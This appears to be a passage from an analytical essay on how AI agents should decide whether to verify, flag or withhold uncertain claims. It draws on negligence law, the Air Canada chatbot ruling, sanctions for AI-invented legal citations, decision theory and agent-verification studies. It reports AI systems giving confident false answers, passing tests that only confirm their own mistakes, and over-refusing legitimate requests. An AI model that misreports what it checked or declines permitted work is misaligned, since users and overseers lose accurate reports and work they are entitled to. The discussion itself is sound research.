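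Lord Templeman approved an earlier judgment on how far a surveyor's inspection should go. A surveyor valuing a modest house would normally allow about half an hour and needn't move furniture or lift carpets. If a defect has left no visible sign, the client bears the risk. But if the surveyor sees something suspicious and "the trail of suspicion leads behind furniture or under carpets", he must take reasonable steps to follow it, even if the job then takes two hours for the same fee.

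This seems a good rule for agents. An agent can start with modest checks, but if a warning appears while it is editing the invoicing code, it should find out what the warning means before it reports that the fix works. Mrs Smith's surveyor, by contrast, saw that the chimney breasts were missing but did not investigate further.

Lord Griffiths considered the practical consequences of allowing or refusing the disclaimer, including the money at stake, which side could better bear the loss, and whether insurance was available. The surveyors could insure themselves and spread the premiums across their customers' fees, but the loss might have ruined Mrs Smith. When an agent flags a claim as unverified, the corresponding question is who suffers if the user doesn't act on the flag. A small company may lose far more by having to correct four thousand invoices than the firm that sold it the agent would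 lose by having the agent run a test each time.

Mrs Smith's case was also stronger because her fee had helped to pay the surveyor. Someone doing a favour has a better case for disclaiming a duty of care than someone doing paid work, though even a volunteer can be liable. The *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference* digest mentions a 1988 case in which a woman sued a friend who had wrongly advised her that a car was in good condition, and the court held that he owed her a duty of care.

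On the question about consequences, Lord Griffiths thought that adviser and client might reasonably agree to exclude liability when "breathtaking sums of money" depend on the advice, because no adviser could insure against such a loss. In Hand's formula, by contrast, a larger possible loss always strengthens the case for a precaution. Lord Griffiths also left open how he would decide cases about industrial property, large blocks of flats or very expensive houses, because prudent buyers of those get their own surveys.

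These views are compatible. When more money is at stake, there should be more checking in total, but perhaps the recipient should do it or pay for it. An agent that tells a bank's engineers which parts of a payment system it hasn't tested may have done enough, if they are going to test the whole system anyway. The same report would not be enough for a shop owner with no engineers.

The recipient's expertise matters even when the sums are smaller. isurv's *Stevenson v Nationwide Building Society* summarises a 1984 case in which a court upheld a valuer's disclaimer. The buyer was an estate agent purchasing two shops, a maisonette and a flat. He would have been familiar with such disclaimers and the other kinds of survey he could have ordered.

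### The airline's chatbot

The surveyors argued that Mrs Smith could have paid for a second opinion. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline made a similar argument about a web page that its customer could have read for free. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same website, which stated that the policy didn't apply after the journey. Moffatt booked two full-price flights, applied for the reduction within the week, and didn't get it.

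Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information on another page of its website. The tribunal said the airline hadn't explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

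The chatbot stated its answer without qualification, and the link beside it didn't mark the answer as unverified. A link suggests that the page has more detail, and perhaps that it supports the answer, so Moffatt had no reason to think the two might conflict. If the chatbot had written, "I have not compared this with our current policy page," Moffatt would have had a reason to click. But Air Canada would then have been asking a grieving customer to make a comparison that it could have made itself, once, for every customer. That flag would probably have failed under Lord Griffiths's questions too.

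This small case offers limited guidance on disclaimers. Air Canada relied on terms in its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal a copy, so the tribunal didn't decide whether a properly drafted disclaimer could have protected the airline.

### Lawyers and invented citations

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure gives lawyers in American federal courts an explicit duty of inquiry. A lawyer who files a document certifies that its contents rest on "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The official notes to the rule's 1983 revision list some of these circumstances, including how much time the lawyer had and whether the lawyer had to rely on the client for the facts.

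Rule 11 lets lawyers allege a fact before they have evidence for it if they specifically flag it as something that further investigation will probably support. They can't do the same for legal arguments, which must already have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The distinction makes sense because the evidence for a fact may be in the opponent's files, which the lawyer can't yet see, while published court decisions can be looked up before filing. An agent could similarly flag claims whose evidence it can't access, such as whether the supplier still accepts the old format, and check those whose evidence it can.

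In July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee concluded in Formal Opinion 512 that how much lawyers must check an AI tool's output depends on the tool and the task. The opinion is non-binding guidance. A lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts, for example, may not need to read them all if they have tested the tool on a smaller set by reading those contracts and comparing them with the summaries. A lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas may need to check less. Before filing anything in court, though, lawyers must review what the tool produced, including its citations, and correct any errors.

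In the contract example, checking the tool can replace checking each claim. This saves a lot of work, but a check on the tool shows only how reliable it usually is. If the case depends on an unusual clause in one contract, somebody still has to read that contract.

Courts have been much stricter about citations, because AI tools sometimes invent cases that look real. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, a lawyer used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to lawyers at a second firm, who used its citations without checking them or knowing that AI had produced them. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master, a retired judge appointed to handle part of the case, found the brief's authorities persuasive, or at least intriguing, until he tried to look them up. In May 2025 he ordered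 the firms to pay about $31,000.

A flag on the outline would have warned the lawyers at the second firm, and leaving it off was a serious failing. But the special master also blamed those lawyers, because they had filed citations that nobody had checked. Likewise, an agent that takes over another agent's notes shouldn't treat a missing flag as evidence that a claim was checked.

In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, a lawyer defending the state's former prisons commissioner used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions and didn't check them. Neither did two colleagues whose names were on the motions. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She considered a fine too weak, since earlier fines and bad publicity hadn't stopped other lawyers from doing the same.

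Hand's formula explains why courts have so little patience with lawyers who cite invented cases. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, while citing an invented one wastes the time of the judge and the other side and can damage the client's case. A note in the brief that nobody had verified the citations would hardly have helped, because the judge would then have had to check them.

### Careless speech

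All of these cases began when someone noticed a particular loss or error. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell are more concerned about errors that nobody notices. Their 2024 article *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* uses the term *careless speech* for output that is plausible, helpful and confident but contains factual inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They argue that even subtle errors could together seriously degrade what a society knows, with particular risks for science, education and public debate.

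"Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?" finds only limited duties to tell the truth in European law, each applying to particular sectors. It therefore proposes a new legal duty on providers, the companies that supply the models, to reduce careless speech. It calls for open, democratic processes to decide what counts as true, rather than leaving that to the companies.

The argument addresses a gap in Hand's formula. The formula requires no check for a single trivial answer, such as the year a supplier was founded. But a provider's choice about how its model handles such questions affects millions of answers, so the total harm may justify work that no single answer would. This gives providers a reason to train models to handle even low-stakes claims carefully.

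A legal duty of truth could involve governments in disputed questions. A provider might also try to satisfy the duty with blanket caveats, so regulators would have to look at how often the model's claims are wrong as well as how it labels them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These duties bind people and companies. An agent pays no damages, can't lose a licence and has no reputation to protect in the way a surveyor does. When an agent carelessly skips a test, the law can act only on whoever built, sold or used it. The agent's behaviour changes only if they respond by changing its training, instructions or tools.

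The incentives also differ. A surveyor on a fixed fee earns nothing more for an extra hour of inspection, so he is tempted to do too little, and the threat of a lawsuit counters that temptation. An agent has no such temptation of its own, and its extra checks often cost the user money and cause delay. A developer who fears lawsuits might therefore train an agent to check too much or to flag everything.

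Courts can also compare a professional with others in the same profession. Lord Templeman explained that a valuer is liable only for a mistake that an average valuer would not have made in the same circumstances. Surveyors have had a long time to settle what an ordinary inspection includes. AI agents have no comparable custom, and what they can easily check changes from year to year. Skipping a one-minute test isn't reasonable just because most agents skip it.

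Finally, a court considering a disclaimer decides who should bear a loss that has already happened. The agent writes before any loss, when its user mainly needs to know what could go wrong. So a flag can be worth writing even if no court would let the company behind the agent rely on it to avoid liability.

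## Calculating when to check, flag or withhold

Hand's formula compares one precaution with doing nothing. An agent with an unconfirmed claim has four options, and flagging helps only if someone else acts on the flag. We can still compare all four on one scale by adding up the time and losses each would cause everyone on average. The model below is an illustration with invented figures, not an established method. It is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and at what values the best option changes.

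### The average cost of each option

Suppose a claim is false with probability p, and acting on it when it is false costs L. If the agent asserts the claim without checking or flagging it, the average loss is pL. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing £2,000 on each job works out to an average loss of £200 per job over many jobs.

If the agent checks the claim, it spends c. The check detects an error, if there is one, with probability d, the detection rate. Missed errors still cause damage, so the total is c + pL(1 − d).

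Reading a flag takes the user some time, a loss of f. With probability r, the uptake, she then runs her own check, which adds a loss of u and reveals an error, if there is one, with probability e. Flagging therefore prevents only a fraction r × e of the losses from errors. If her check would catch 80 percent of errors but she runs it only 30 percent of the time, the flag prevents 24 percent of those losses.

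If the agent withholds the claim or the action, people lose k by going without it. This loss doesn't depend on L, because nobody acts on the claim.

| Option | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Bare assertion | pL |
| Flag | f + ru + pL(1 − re) |
| Check | c + pL(1 − d) |
| Withholding | k |

The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected loss, counting the burden of checking. Checking a claim is better than asserting it unchecked when c + pL(1 − d) < pL, which simplifies to c < dpL. Here c is the burden of checking, p is the probability that the claim is wrong, L is the loss if an error goes uncaught, and d is the fraction of errors a check catches. This is Hand's formula with a detection rate added, because a check that catches 80 percent of errors removes only 80 percent of the expected loss.

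Checking is better than flagging when c < f + ru + pL(d − re). Here f + ru is the trouble the user avoids when the agent checks, and pL(d − re) is the extra loss that the check prevents. Higher stakes strengthen the case for checking if the agent would catch more errors than the user would after seeing a flag (d > re), and the case for flagging if the user would catch more (re > d).

A flag is better than a bare assertion only when f + ru is less than repL, so for a trivial claim, the effort of reading and following up the flag outweighs its benefit.

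### The repair and the file format

We can now return to the two claims about the invoicing code, with new figures. We assume each claim has a 10 percent chance of being false. Reading a flag costs £1 of the user's time, and her own check costs £20 and catches 80 percent of errors. A novice acts on 30 percent of flags and an expert on 90 percent. (An expert's checks would probably also catch more errors, but the example uses the same rate for both.) The agent's one-minute test costs £0.50 and catches 80 percent of errors. Asking the supplier costs £300, mostly because of the two-day delay, and catches 95 percent.

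| Option | If an error costs £2,000 | If an error costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | £200 | £2,000 |
| Flag to a novice | £159 | £1,527 |
| Flag to an expert | £75 | £579 |
| Running the test (repair only) | £40.50 | £400.50 |
| Asking the supplier (format only) | £310 | £400 |

The agent should run the test whoever the user is. With these figures, testing the claim is better than flagging it as unverified, however much an error would cost. Testing is also better than stating the claim with neither a test nor a flag if an error would cost more than £6.25.

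Whether the agent must check the file format or may flag it as unverified depends on how much a rejected file would cost. At £2,000, asking the supplier costs more than saying nothing at all, so a flag is enough. At £20,000, the agent must confirm the format. The threshold is about £4,100 for a novice user and £12,200 for an expert. Between those figures, the agent must check the claim for a novice but may flag it for an expert, even though the evidence is the same.

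A flag costs the novice £159 on average, of which £152 is loss from errors she never finds. These crossovers depend heavily on how often real readers follow up a flag, and that rate needs to be found by experiment.

Now suppose the company could hold the file back and send the order on paper for £500. If a rejected file would cost £20,000, asking the supplier is still cheaper than withholding the file. The two options cost the same when a rejected file would cost £40,000, and above that the agent should withhold it.

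If the file has to go out tonight, there is no time to ask the supplier, and the office manager can't act on a flag. The agent then only has to compare the expected loss with the £500. It should send the file if a rejection would cost less than £5,000, and otherwise hold it back. It should still tell the office manager in the morning what it assumed.

### Relaxing the assumptions

In the model, checks never raise false alarms. In practice, a clerk at the supplier might wrongly say that the old format no longer works. If that happens in 5 percent of the cases where the old format still works, and the company then spends £2,000 converting its files needlessly, asking costs another £90 on average. The expert's crossover rises from £12,200 to about £16,100, if her own checks raise no false alarms. Doctors face the same problem with imperfect tests. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making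 for TB* explains, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out when to test a patient by weighing how often a test misses disease and how often it finds disease that isn't there.

The model also leaves out the cost of repairing a detected error. If converting the files properly costs £1,000, finding the error saves the company only L minus £1,000, so both crossovers rise by £1,000. When the repair would cost more than the loss, there is no reason to look for the error.

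A third simplification is that users never check unflagged claims. If the expert would run the new code half the time anyway, a bare assertion about a £2,000 risk costs £130 on average instead of £200, and a flag saves £55 instead of £125. Flagging some claims may also lead her to assume that the agent has checked the others and to stop checking them herself.

Finally, the agent can check a claim and then flag what the check didn't cover. The test leaves an average loss of £40. If it used only sterling invoices and the expert can examine the foreign-currency ones, a flag about them costs £19 on average and saves up to £29. If she can only run the same test again, the flag saves nothing. So when the agent flags a claim it has checked, it should name what the check left out, and it should omit the flag if nobody could usefully look further.

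### Information has value only if it can change a decision

The inequalities above are a simple case of *value of information*, which is how much learning something improves the decision that follows. Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard was dissatisfied with Claude Shannon's information theory because it measures how surprising a message is but ignores its consequences. If losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either carries the same amount of information in Shannon's sense.

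Howard sets an upper limit on the value of information by imagining a clairvoyant who always answers correctly. No real investigation can be worth more than the clairvoyant's answer. For a repair that risks £2,000, that answer is worth £200, so the agent can reject any check that costs more than £200 without estimating its detection rate. This rules out asking the supplier, which would cost £300.

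Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost of doing the work could be anything from 0 to 1, in arbitrary units of money, and the lowest rival bid could be anything from 0 to 2, with all values in each range equally likely. The best bid without further information is 5/4, which gives an average profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would add only 1/96 to the average profit. Learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96, although its range is only twice as wide.

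The difference comes from what the company can do with each answer. If it knows the rival bid, it can bid just below it, or stay out when that bid is too low to beat at a profit. Knowing its own cost only helps it adjust a bid that may lose anyway. An agent that checks whatever it is least certain about makes a similar mistake, because it may be very unsure about something that doesn't affect the job.

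Knowing both figures is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. So an agent that evaluates each check separately can undervalue a pair. For example, the supplier's format guide and the version number in the company's software may each be useless without the other.

In a 1967 follow-up article, Howard calculated how the value varies from one contract to the next. Learning its own cost makes no difference to the company's profit with probability 19/32 and lowers it with probability 7/32. Profit can be lower because the company adjusts its bid sensibly but is unlucky with the rival's bid. So a check may have been worth making even if it turned out to be useless.

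The same principle applies in medicine. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* states that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how doctors manage the patient. Similarly, if the agent will send the file whatever the supplier replies, asking the supplier can't prevent a loss.

Researchers have begun to build this calculation into agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model estimate how much each possible question to the user would improve its final choice, subtract a penalty for the user's effort, and ask only if the result was positive. The tasks included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, the method scored 14.14 on these two tasks, against 11.49 for the best version of an agent that asked until its confidence passed a fixed threshold.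 Across all the tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, Dong and colleagues chose the points and penalties themselves, while an agent at work has to find out how much harm an error would do.

*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures the value of a question with a solver rather than anyone's opinion. The solver calculates how much worse a plan could turn out if a particular fact stays hidden. The benchmark also includes matched cases in which the hidden fact doesn't change the plan, so an agent gains nothing by asking about it.

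### Acting, checking and abstaining

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that higher stakes strengthen the case for checking only up to a point. They study agents that act on facts saved in earlier sessions. In their example, an agent stored a customer's address sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. It can reasonably send printed documents there without asking. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should decline to send the parcel. The memory is the same in both cases, so a score based on the memory alone couldn't determine the right action for both.

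The proof assumes that the agent can act, make one check or abstain, and that abstaining has a fixed cost, like k above. The check is equally reliable for true and false claims, so it sometimes raises false alarms. After a bad answer, the agent can abstain but can't repair the problem for free.

Suppose the supplier's reply is right 95 percent of the time, and keep the other figures: a 10 percent chance that the format has changed, £300 to ask and £500 to withhold the file. A reassuring reply arrives 86 percent of the time and lowers the chance of a problem from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent. A worrying reply arrives 14 percent of the time and raises it to about 68 percent. In the range where the agent would follow the reply, asking costs:

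- £300 for the question
- £70 on average for withholding the file after a worrying reply (14 percent of £500)
- 0.5 percent of L, for the files that the supplier rejects despite a reassuring reply

Sending the file without asking costs 10 percent of L, and withholding it costs £500. So the agent should send the file if a rejection would cost less than about £3,900, ask if it would cost between £3,900 and £26,000, and withhold the file above that. The threshold for withholding was £40,000 in the earlier calculation because that calculation assumed the supplier never raised false alarms and the company repaired detected errors for free.

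When a rejection would cost more than £86,000, the expected loss stays above £500 even after a reassuring reply. The agent would withhold the file whatever the supplier answered, so it gains nothing by asking. Between £26,000 and £86,000, the reply could change the decision, but it wouldn't save enough to cover the £300.

A perfect check is different because a reassuring answer removes all the risk. It remains worthwhile however high the stakes are, as long as c is less than (1 − p)k. The format is fine in nine cases out of ten, and in those cases a perfect check saves the company the £500 it would otherwise spend on withholding, so the agent could pay up to £450 for the check. If it cost more, withholding would be the better choice at high stakes.

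Doctors have long used a similar three-way rule. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes the version Pauker published with a colleague in 1980. For fixed stakes, a doctor does nothing if a disease is unlikely enough, treats it without testing if it is likely enough, and tests in between. Wang and colleagues instead vary the stakes for a given probability.

The proof leaves out an option the agent usually has, which is to flag the claim to someone who could check it. In part of the range, flagging it to an expert might be better than asking or withholding. But the proof shows why "always check when the stakes are high" is a poor rule if the only available check is unreliable.

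Wang and colleagues also built a gate that decides whether an agent should act, check or abstain, and tested it on simulated tasks. One experiment varied only the size of the loss, keeping the action and evidence the same. The gate checked 0 percent of the low-loss cases, 15.8 percent of the medium-loss cases and 62.8 percent of the high-loss cases. A version that ignored the loss checked 15.8 percent at every level. At the highest level, it went ahead harmfully in 64.2 percent of cases, compared with none for the full gate. At the medium level, the two versions did equally badly. A rule that minimises average loss allows harm when the loss assigned to it is small enough, so the rule depends heavily on those losses being estimated correctly.

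In the main comparison, a policy of checking everything possible still allowed harmful actions in 23.67 percent of cases, because it didn't account for the risk that remained when its checks ran out. The gate allowed none and spent 38 percent less on checks, but it approved an action in only 44 percent of cases. The gate did less well when the researchers moved its core to AppWorld, another simulated environment. It allowed harmful actions in 7.89 percent of cases, and the agent completed slightly fewer tasks than with a simpler gate that chose its checks in advance.

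One result supports Howard's point about pairs of facts. On development tasks, a gate that evaluated only one check at a time approved 17 percent of the safe actions, while one that could also evaluate two checks together approved all of them.

### Choosing between a cheap check and an expensive one

An agent can often choose how thoroughly to check. Instead of running the £0.50 test, it might recalculate last year's invoices for £25 and catch 95 percent of errors. This costs £24.50 more and raises the detection rate by 15 percentage points. If faulty code would cost £2,000, the higher rate prevents another £30 of loss on average, so the recalculation is just worth it. If faulty code would cost £1,000, the quick test is enough.

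*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (Anand and Singh, 2026) derives a rule of this kind for agents that pass work along a chain. In its model, a check can catch errors that a step inherits but not errors that the step itself introduces. If each step introduces an error 10 percent of the time and nobody checks, 41 percent of the work is wrong after five steps and 93 percent after twenty-five. If checks catch 60 percent of inherited errors, the share of wrong work levels off at about 16 percent as the chain gets longer. An agent that writes notes for other agents should therefore include in L the later errors that its notes could cause.

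Anand and Singh focus mainly on a cheap check that may have stopped working without anyone noticing. Suppose a fault makes the agent's test program catch only a fifth of the errors it normally would. Running it on the £2,000 repair then costs £168.50 on average, more than flagging the claim to a novice. The agent will also report in good faith that the test passed, so the user has less reason to check for herself.

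In the model, the agent should use the check that takes fewer resources while it is fairly sure that check works, then switch to one that takes more but doesn't share the first check's possible fault. In one set of figures, the agent should switch when the chance that the first check is faulty reaches about 35 percent. If the second check takes too many resources, the best choice after that point may be not to check. Testing the first check is worthwhile only if the result would change which check the agent uses. The invoicing agent can easily do this by putting a deliberate mistake in a copy of the code and seeing whether the test fails.

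Anand and Singh tested these rules on simulated errors with costs they chose by hand. Their results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how much real agents would gain.

### When nobody knows the probability or the loss

Agents rarely know p or L as exactly as these examples suggest, but often they only need to know whether the expected loss, pL, is above or below a threshold. The one-minute test is worth running if pL is more than about 63 pence. Asking the supplier is better than flagging the format to a novice if pL is more than about £410, and better than flagging it to an expert if pL is more than about £1,220. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of error is between 2 and 20 percent and the loss between £500 and £5,000. Then pL is between £10 and £1,000, and the agent should run the test anywhere in that range. If the user is an expert, asking the supplier is never the cheapest option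 in that range, and the agent should flag the format unless pL is below about £26, where a flag costs more than it saves. If the user is a novice, the agent needs a narrower estimate to decide whether to ask the supplier, because pL could be on either side of £410.

In that case the agent can ask her what would happen if the supplier rejected a file. She may know at once, and answering would take her a minute rather than two days. An agent can often find out what is at stake with less effort than it would need to check the claim.

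The chance of error is harder to estimate because the obvious source, the agent's own confidence, can be unreliable. When Wang and colleagues gave their gate the agent's raw confidence, it approved 99 percent of the proposed actions, and two thirds of all cases ended in harm. When they adjusted the confidence beforehand to match how often similar memories had proved wrong, the gate approved a third of the actions, and none did harm. A company could likewise record how often its agent's untested repairs fail and use that rate for p.

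*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that the people responsible for a system should decide in advance which actions have a high impact and label the tools accordingly, rather than have the agent judge this from the wording of a request. That makes sense, since a request to "send the usual file" sounds the same whether a rejection would cost £50 or £50,000. But a fixed label for each tool can't capture every difference between jobs, so the agent may still need to ask.

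People often make these judgements without figures. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians usually weigh harm and benefit intuitively. They may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. An office manager could set a similar threshold by saying how many needless delays she would accept to avoid one rejected file. If she would accept twenty, she would want the agent to ask once the chance of rejection reaches about 5 percent.

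Her answer may not match the calculation. *The threshold model revisited* reports that doctors seldom use the threshold model at the bedside, and that they act above or below its thresholds. Some may be making mistakes, but others may care about something the calculation leaves out.

### Very large losses

A 10 percent chance of losing £20,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing £2 million both have an average cost of £2,000. A small company would consider the second risk worse, because it could survive losing £20,000 but not £2 million. Howard wrote in his 1967 article that few decision-makers would be content to judge ventures by expected returns alone, and that most would also want to know how likely each outcome was.

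One standard remedy is to work out how much the company would pay to be rid of the risk. In a 1980 article on risks to life, which Howard and Matheson also reprint, Howard uses a formula for people's attitude to risk that we can apply here. If T is the company's *risk tolerance*, a sum that is larger the less the company minds taking risks, the payment is T × ln(1 − p + pe^(L/T)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the user's detection rate. With a risk tolerance of £500,000, the company would pay about £2,040 to avoid a 10 percent chance of losing £20,000, and about £26,000 to avoid a 0.1 percent chance of losing £2 million. A check that costs more than the average loss it prevents can therefore easily be worth making.

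Probability estimates also become less reliable as the probabilities get smaller. An agent can learn from experience that one repair in ten fails, but it has hardly any evidence about a disaster that it estimates will happen once in ten thousand jobs. If the true rate is one in a thousand, the expected loss is ten times what the agent calculated.

A company can protect itself by setting a limit that the calculation can't override. The gate built by Wang and colleagues doesn't approve an action with more than a 5 percent chance of a loss above a chosen size, even if acting would be cheaper on average. This guards against some bad trades, but someone still has to choose the size of the loss and estimate its chance.

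### Costs and losses that fall on different people

All these totals count costs equally, whoever pays them. If a provider sells its agent at a fixed price, the provider pays 50 pence for the test, while the user pays for reading the flag, running her own check and correcting the invoices. An agent trained only to minimise the provider's costs would never run the test. It would flag the repair or say nothing, and either would look like a saving because the user's costs weren't counted.

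The user may leave out other people's losses too. Suppose a rejected file would cost the company £500 and the supplier £19,500, because the supplier's production line would stop. If the agent counts only the company's loss, flagging the format to an expert costs £33 on average and asking the supplier costs £302.50, so it flags the format. If it counts both losses, it should ask the supplier.

Wang and colleagues want anyone who sets the losses by hand to document them and have them audited, because a mistake in them silently changes when the agent acts. They also point out that excessive caution harms users whose legitimate requests the agent declines.

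Adding up everyone's losses may not settle whether the agent can go ahead. In his 1980 article, Howard argues that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent, even if the benefits to others would be greater. He was writing about the risk of death, which is much more serious than a late delivery, but consent matters for financial risks too. The company can read a flag about the old format and decide to risk its own £500, but the supplier, who could lose £19,500, hasn't seen the flag or agreed to the risk.

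## What a check costs and what it establishes

The calculations above are for a one-minute test assumed to catch 80 percent of errors. An agent seldom knows what share of errors its test catches, which depends on what the test checks. A test that takes almost no effort can be well worth doing, but it can also miss almost every error.

### From rereading to asking a third party

The table lists eight kinds of check, roughly from cheapest to dearest, with examples from the invoicing job.

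| Check | What it uses | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the request and the edit | Seconds of computing | A part of the request that the agent forgot | Anything that shows only when the code runs |
| Parser or type checker | Seconds of computing | Malformed code, or text where a number belongs | A formula that adds up the wrong amounts |
| Existing test suite | Seconds to hours of computing, and sometimes side effects such as real emails | Old features that the edit broke | Anything nobody has written a test for |
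| New test | The work of writing it as well as running it | The fault the agent had in mind | Faults that come from misunderstanding the request |
| Source lookup | Seconds, and sometimes a fee | A tax rate that differs from the official one | An outdated source, or a rate that doesn't apply to this customer |
| Independent reviewer | Minutes or hours of attention | A wrong assumption about how the company gives discounts | Mistakes that the reviewer would also make |
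| Physical measurement | Equipment, travel and delay | A parcel that weighs more than the invoice states | The parcels nobody weighed |
| Third party's confirmation | Days of waiting, a stranger's attention and some loss of privacy | A new file format that only the supplier knows about | A clerk's mistake, or a change next month |

The order varies from job to job. A large test suite may run for hours, while the supplier's clerk may answer the phone at once. A test that emails real customers takes two seconds but could do the most harm of any check in the table.

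Rereading comes first because it takes little effort. It helps most when the agent rereads the user's request rather than its own reasoning. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had a language model classify 4,787 failures by coding agents, and in about one in seven the agent had left out part of the user's request.

A *type checker* reads code without running it to look for values of the wrong kind, and can cover lines that no test reaches. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a program in which a type checker found an error that the tests had missed, which the model then fixed in one round. This is a single case, and the type checker had little left to find because the model had solved all 164 problems in a standard set without help from types.

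The most demanding checks have limits too. Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* that a physical measurement can be noisy, late, incomplete or only a proxy for what one wants to know. A third party's answer may also settle a different question from the one that needs checking. Yin distinguishes evidence that someone authorised an action from evidence that the action worked. If the supplier's clerk replies "Fine, send it", the company has permission to send the file but doesn't know whether the supplier's software can read it.

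### Looking up citations

We have good figures on both the cost and the errors of one kind of source lookup, checking citations. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) presents a collection of 2,526 references for testing programs that look for invented citations. Some references are genuine, and others have faults such as a made-up title, swapped authors or the wrong conference. The table gives results for 1,119 of these references. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication, and bibtex-updater is a rule-based tool that compares a reference with several databases. The last column assumes that 2 percent of references are faulty, which Kim and colleagues consider realistic for conference submissions.

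| Checker | Estimated cost per 1,000 references | Faulty references caught | False alarms on genuine references | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup | About $0 | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| bibtex-updater | About $0 | 82% | 5% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least $3.30 | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | $1.55 | 84% | 41% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | $5.61 | 97% | 48% | 4% |

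Newer models have replaced these, and Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so its results are probably a best case. But the arithmetic in the last column applies to any checker. Among 1,000 references, 20 are faulty and 980 are genuine. Sonnet 4.6 catches about 18 of the faulty ones but raises false alarms on about 158 of the genuine ones, because there are so many more of them. If a person needs two minutes to look into each alarm, the $3 check creates nearly six hours of work. Looking into the alarms from bibtex-updater takes a little over two hours, but bibtex-updater catches two fewer faulty references.

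An alarm is more likely to be correct when errors are common. If 30 percent of the references were faulty, about 71 percent of Sonnet's alarms would be correct. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a third of the brief's citations were wrong, so most alarms would have been worth following up. An agent checking a careful author's bibliography should expect most of its alarms to be false and check further before telling anyone that a reference is invented.

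Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases helped it catch more faulty references, but it still flagged nearly half of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues think this is because the model tended to treat a reference as invented when one database had no record of it, even though real papers are often missing from one database or another. To isolate the effect, they applied fixed rules to the results from three databases. Flagging every reference whose title was missing from at least one database caught 84 percent of the faulty references but also flagged 73 percent of the genuine ones. Flagging only those missing from all three reduced false alarms to 5 percent of genuine references, but it caught only 25 percent of the faulty ones, because a faulty reference with a real title and the wrong authors still matches.

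A lookup can also fail because the database is down or rejects the request, as happened with one database during the study. An agent that reads this failure as "no such paper" treats a check that never happened as evidence against the author. It should instead report that the lookup failed.

The best results came from using the checks in sequence. When bibtex-updater went first and passed only the references it couldn't decide to Sonnet 4.6, the two together caught 99 percent of faulty references and wrongly flagged 4 percent of genuine ones. These figures are also probably a best case, but the design makes sense for other jobs, where an agent can run a less demanding check first and save the more demanding one for the claims left unresolved.

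HALLMARK tests whether a reference's details are right. Even a perfect score would not show whether the paper supports the sentence that cites it. Checking that requires someone to read the paper.

### When the tests pass

Cuadron and Gupta gave ten coding agents chains of twenty requests, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source projects. Each request built on the code the agent had left after the previous one. After every request, the researchers ran hidden tests without telling the agent the results.

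The agents ran their own tests before 97 percent of their submissions. Overall, 8.6 percent of submissions failed the hidden tests for their request, compared with 8.3 percent of those submitted after the agents' own tests had passed.

The agents' tests may still have been useful, because an agent can fix the errors its tests reveal before submitting, and these figures don't count fixed errors. But a pass gave almost no information about whether errors remained. According to Cuadron and Gupta, agents test what they wrote rather than what the user asked for. Suppose the company applies discounts before tax and the invoicing agent thinks it applies them afterward. The agent will write the wrong formula and then a test that expects the wrong total, and the code will pass.

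Running the project's own test suite didn't seem to help either. In a sample of 600 requests from earlier runs with five of the models, agents ran the suite before 85 percent of the submissions that contained a missed error and 80 percent of the correct ones. The difference could be chance, and agents may run the suite more often when a request is hard, so this isn't evidence that running it does harm.

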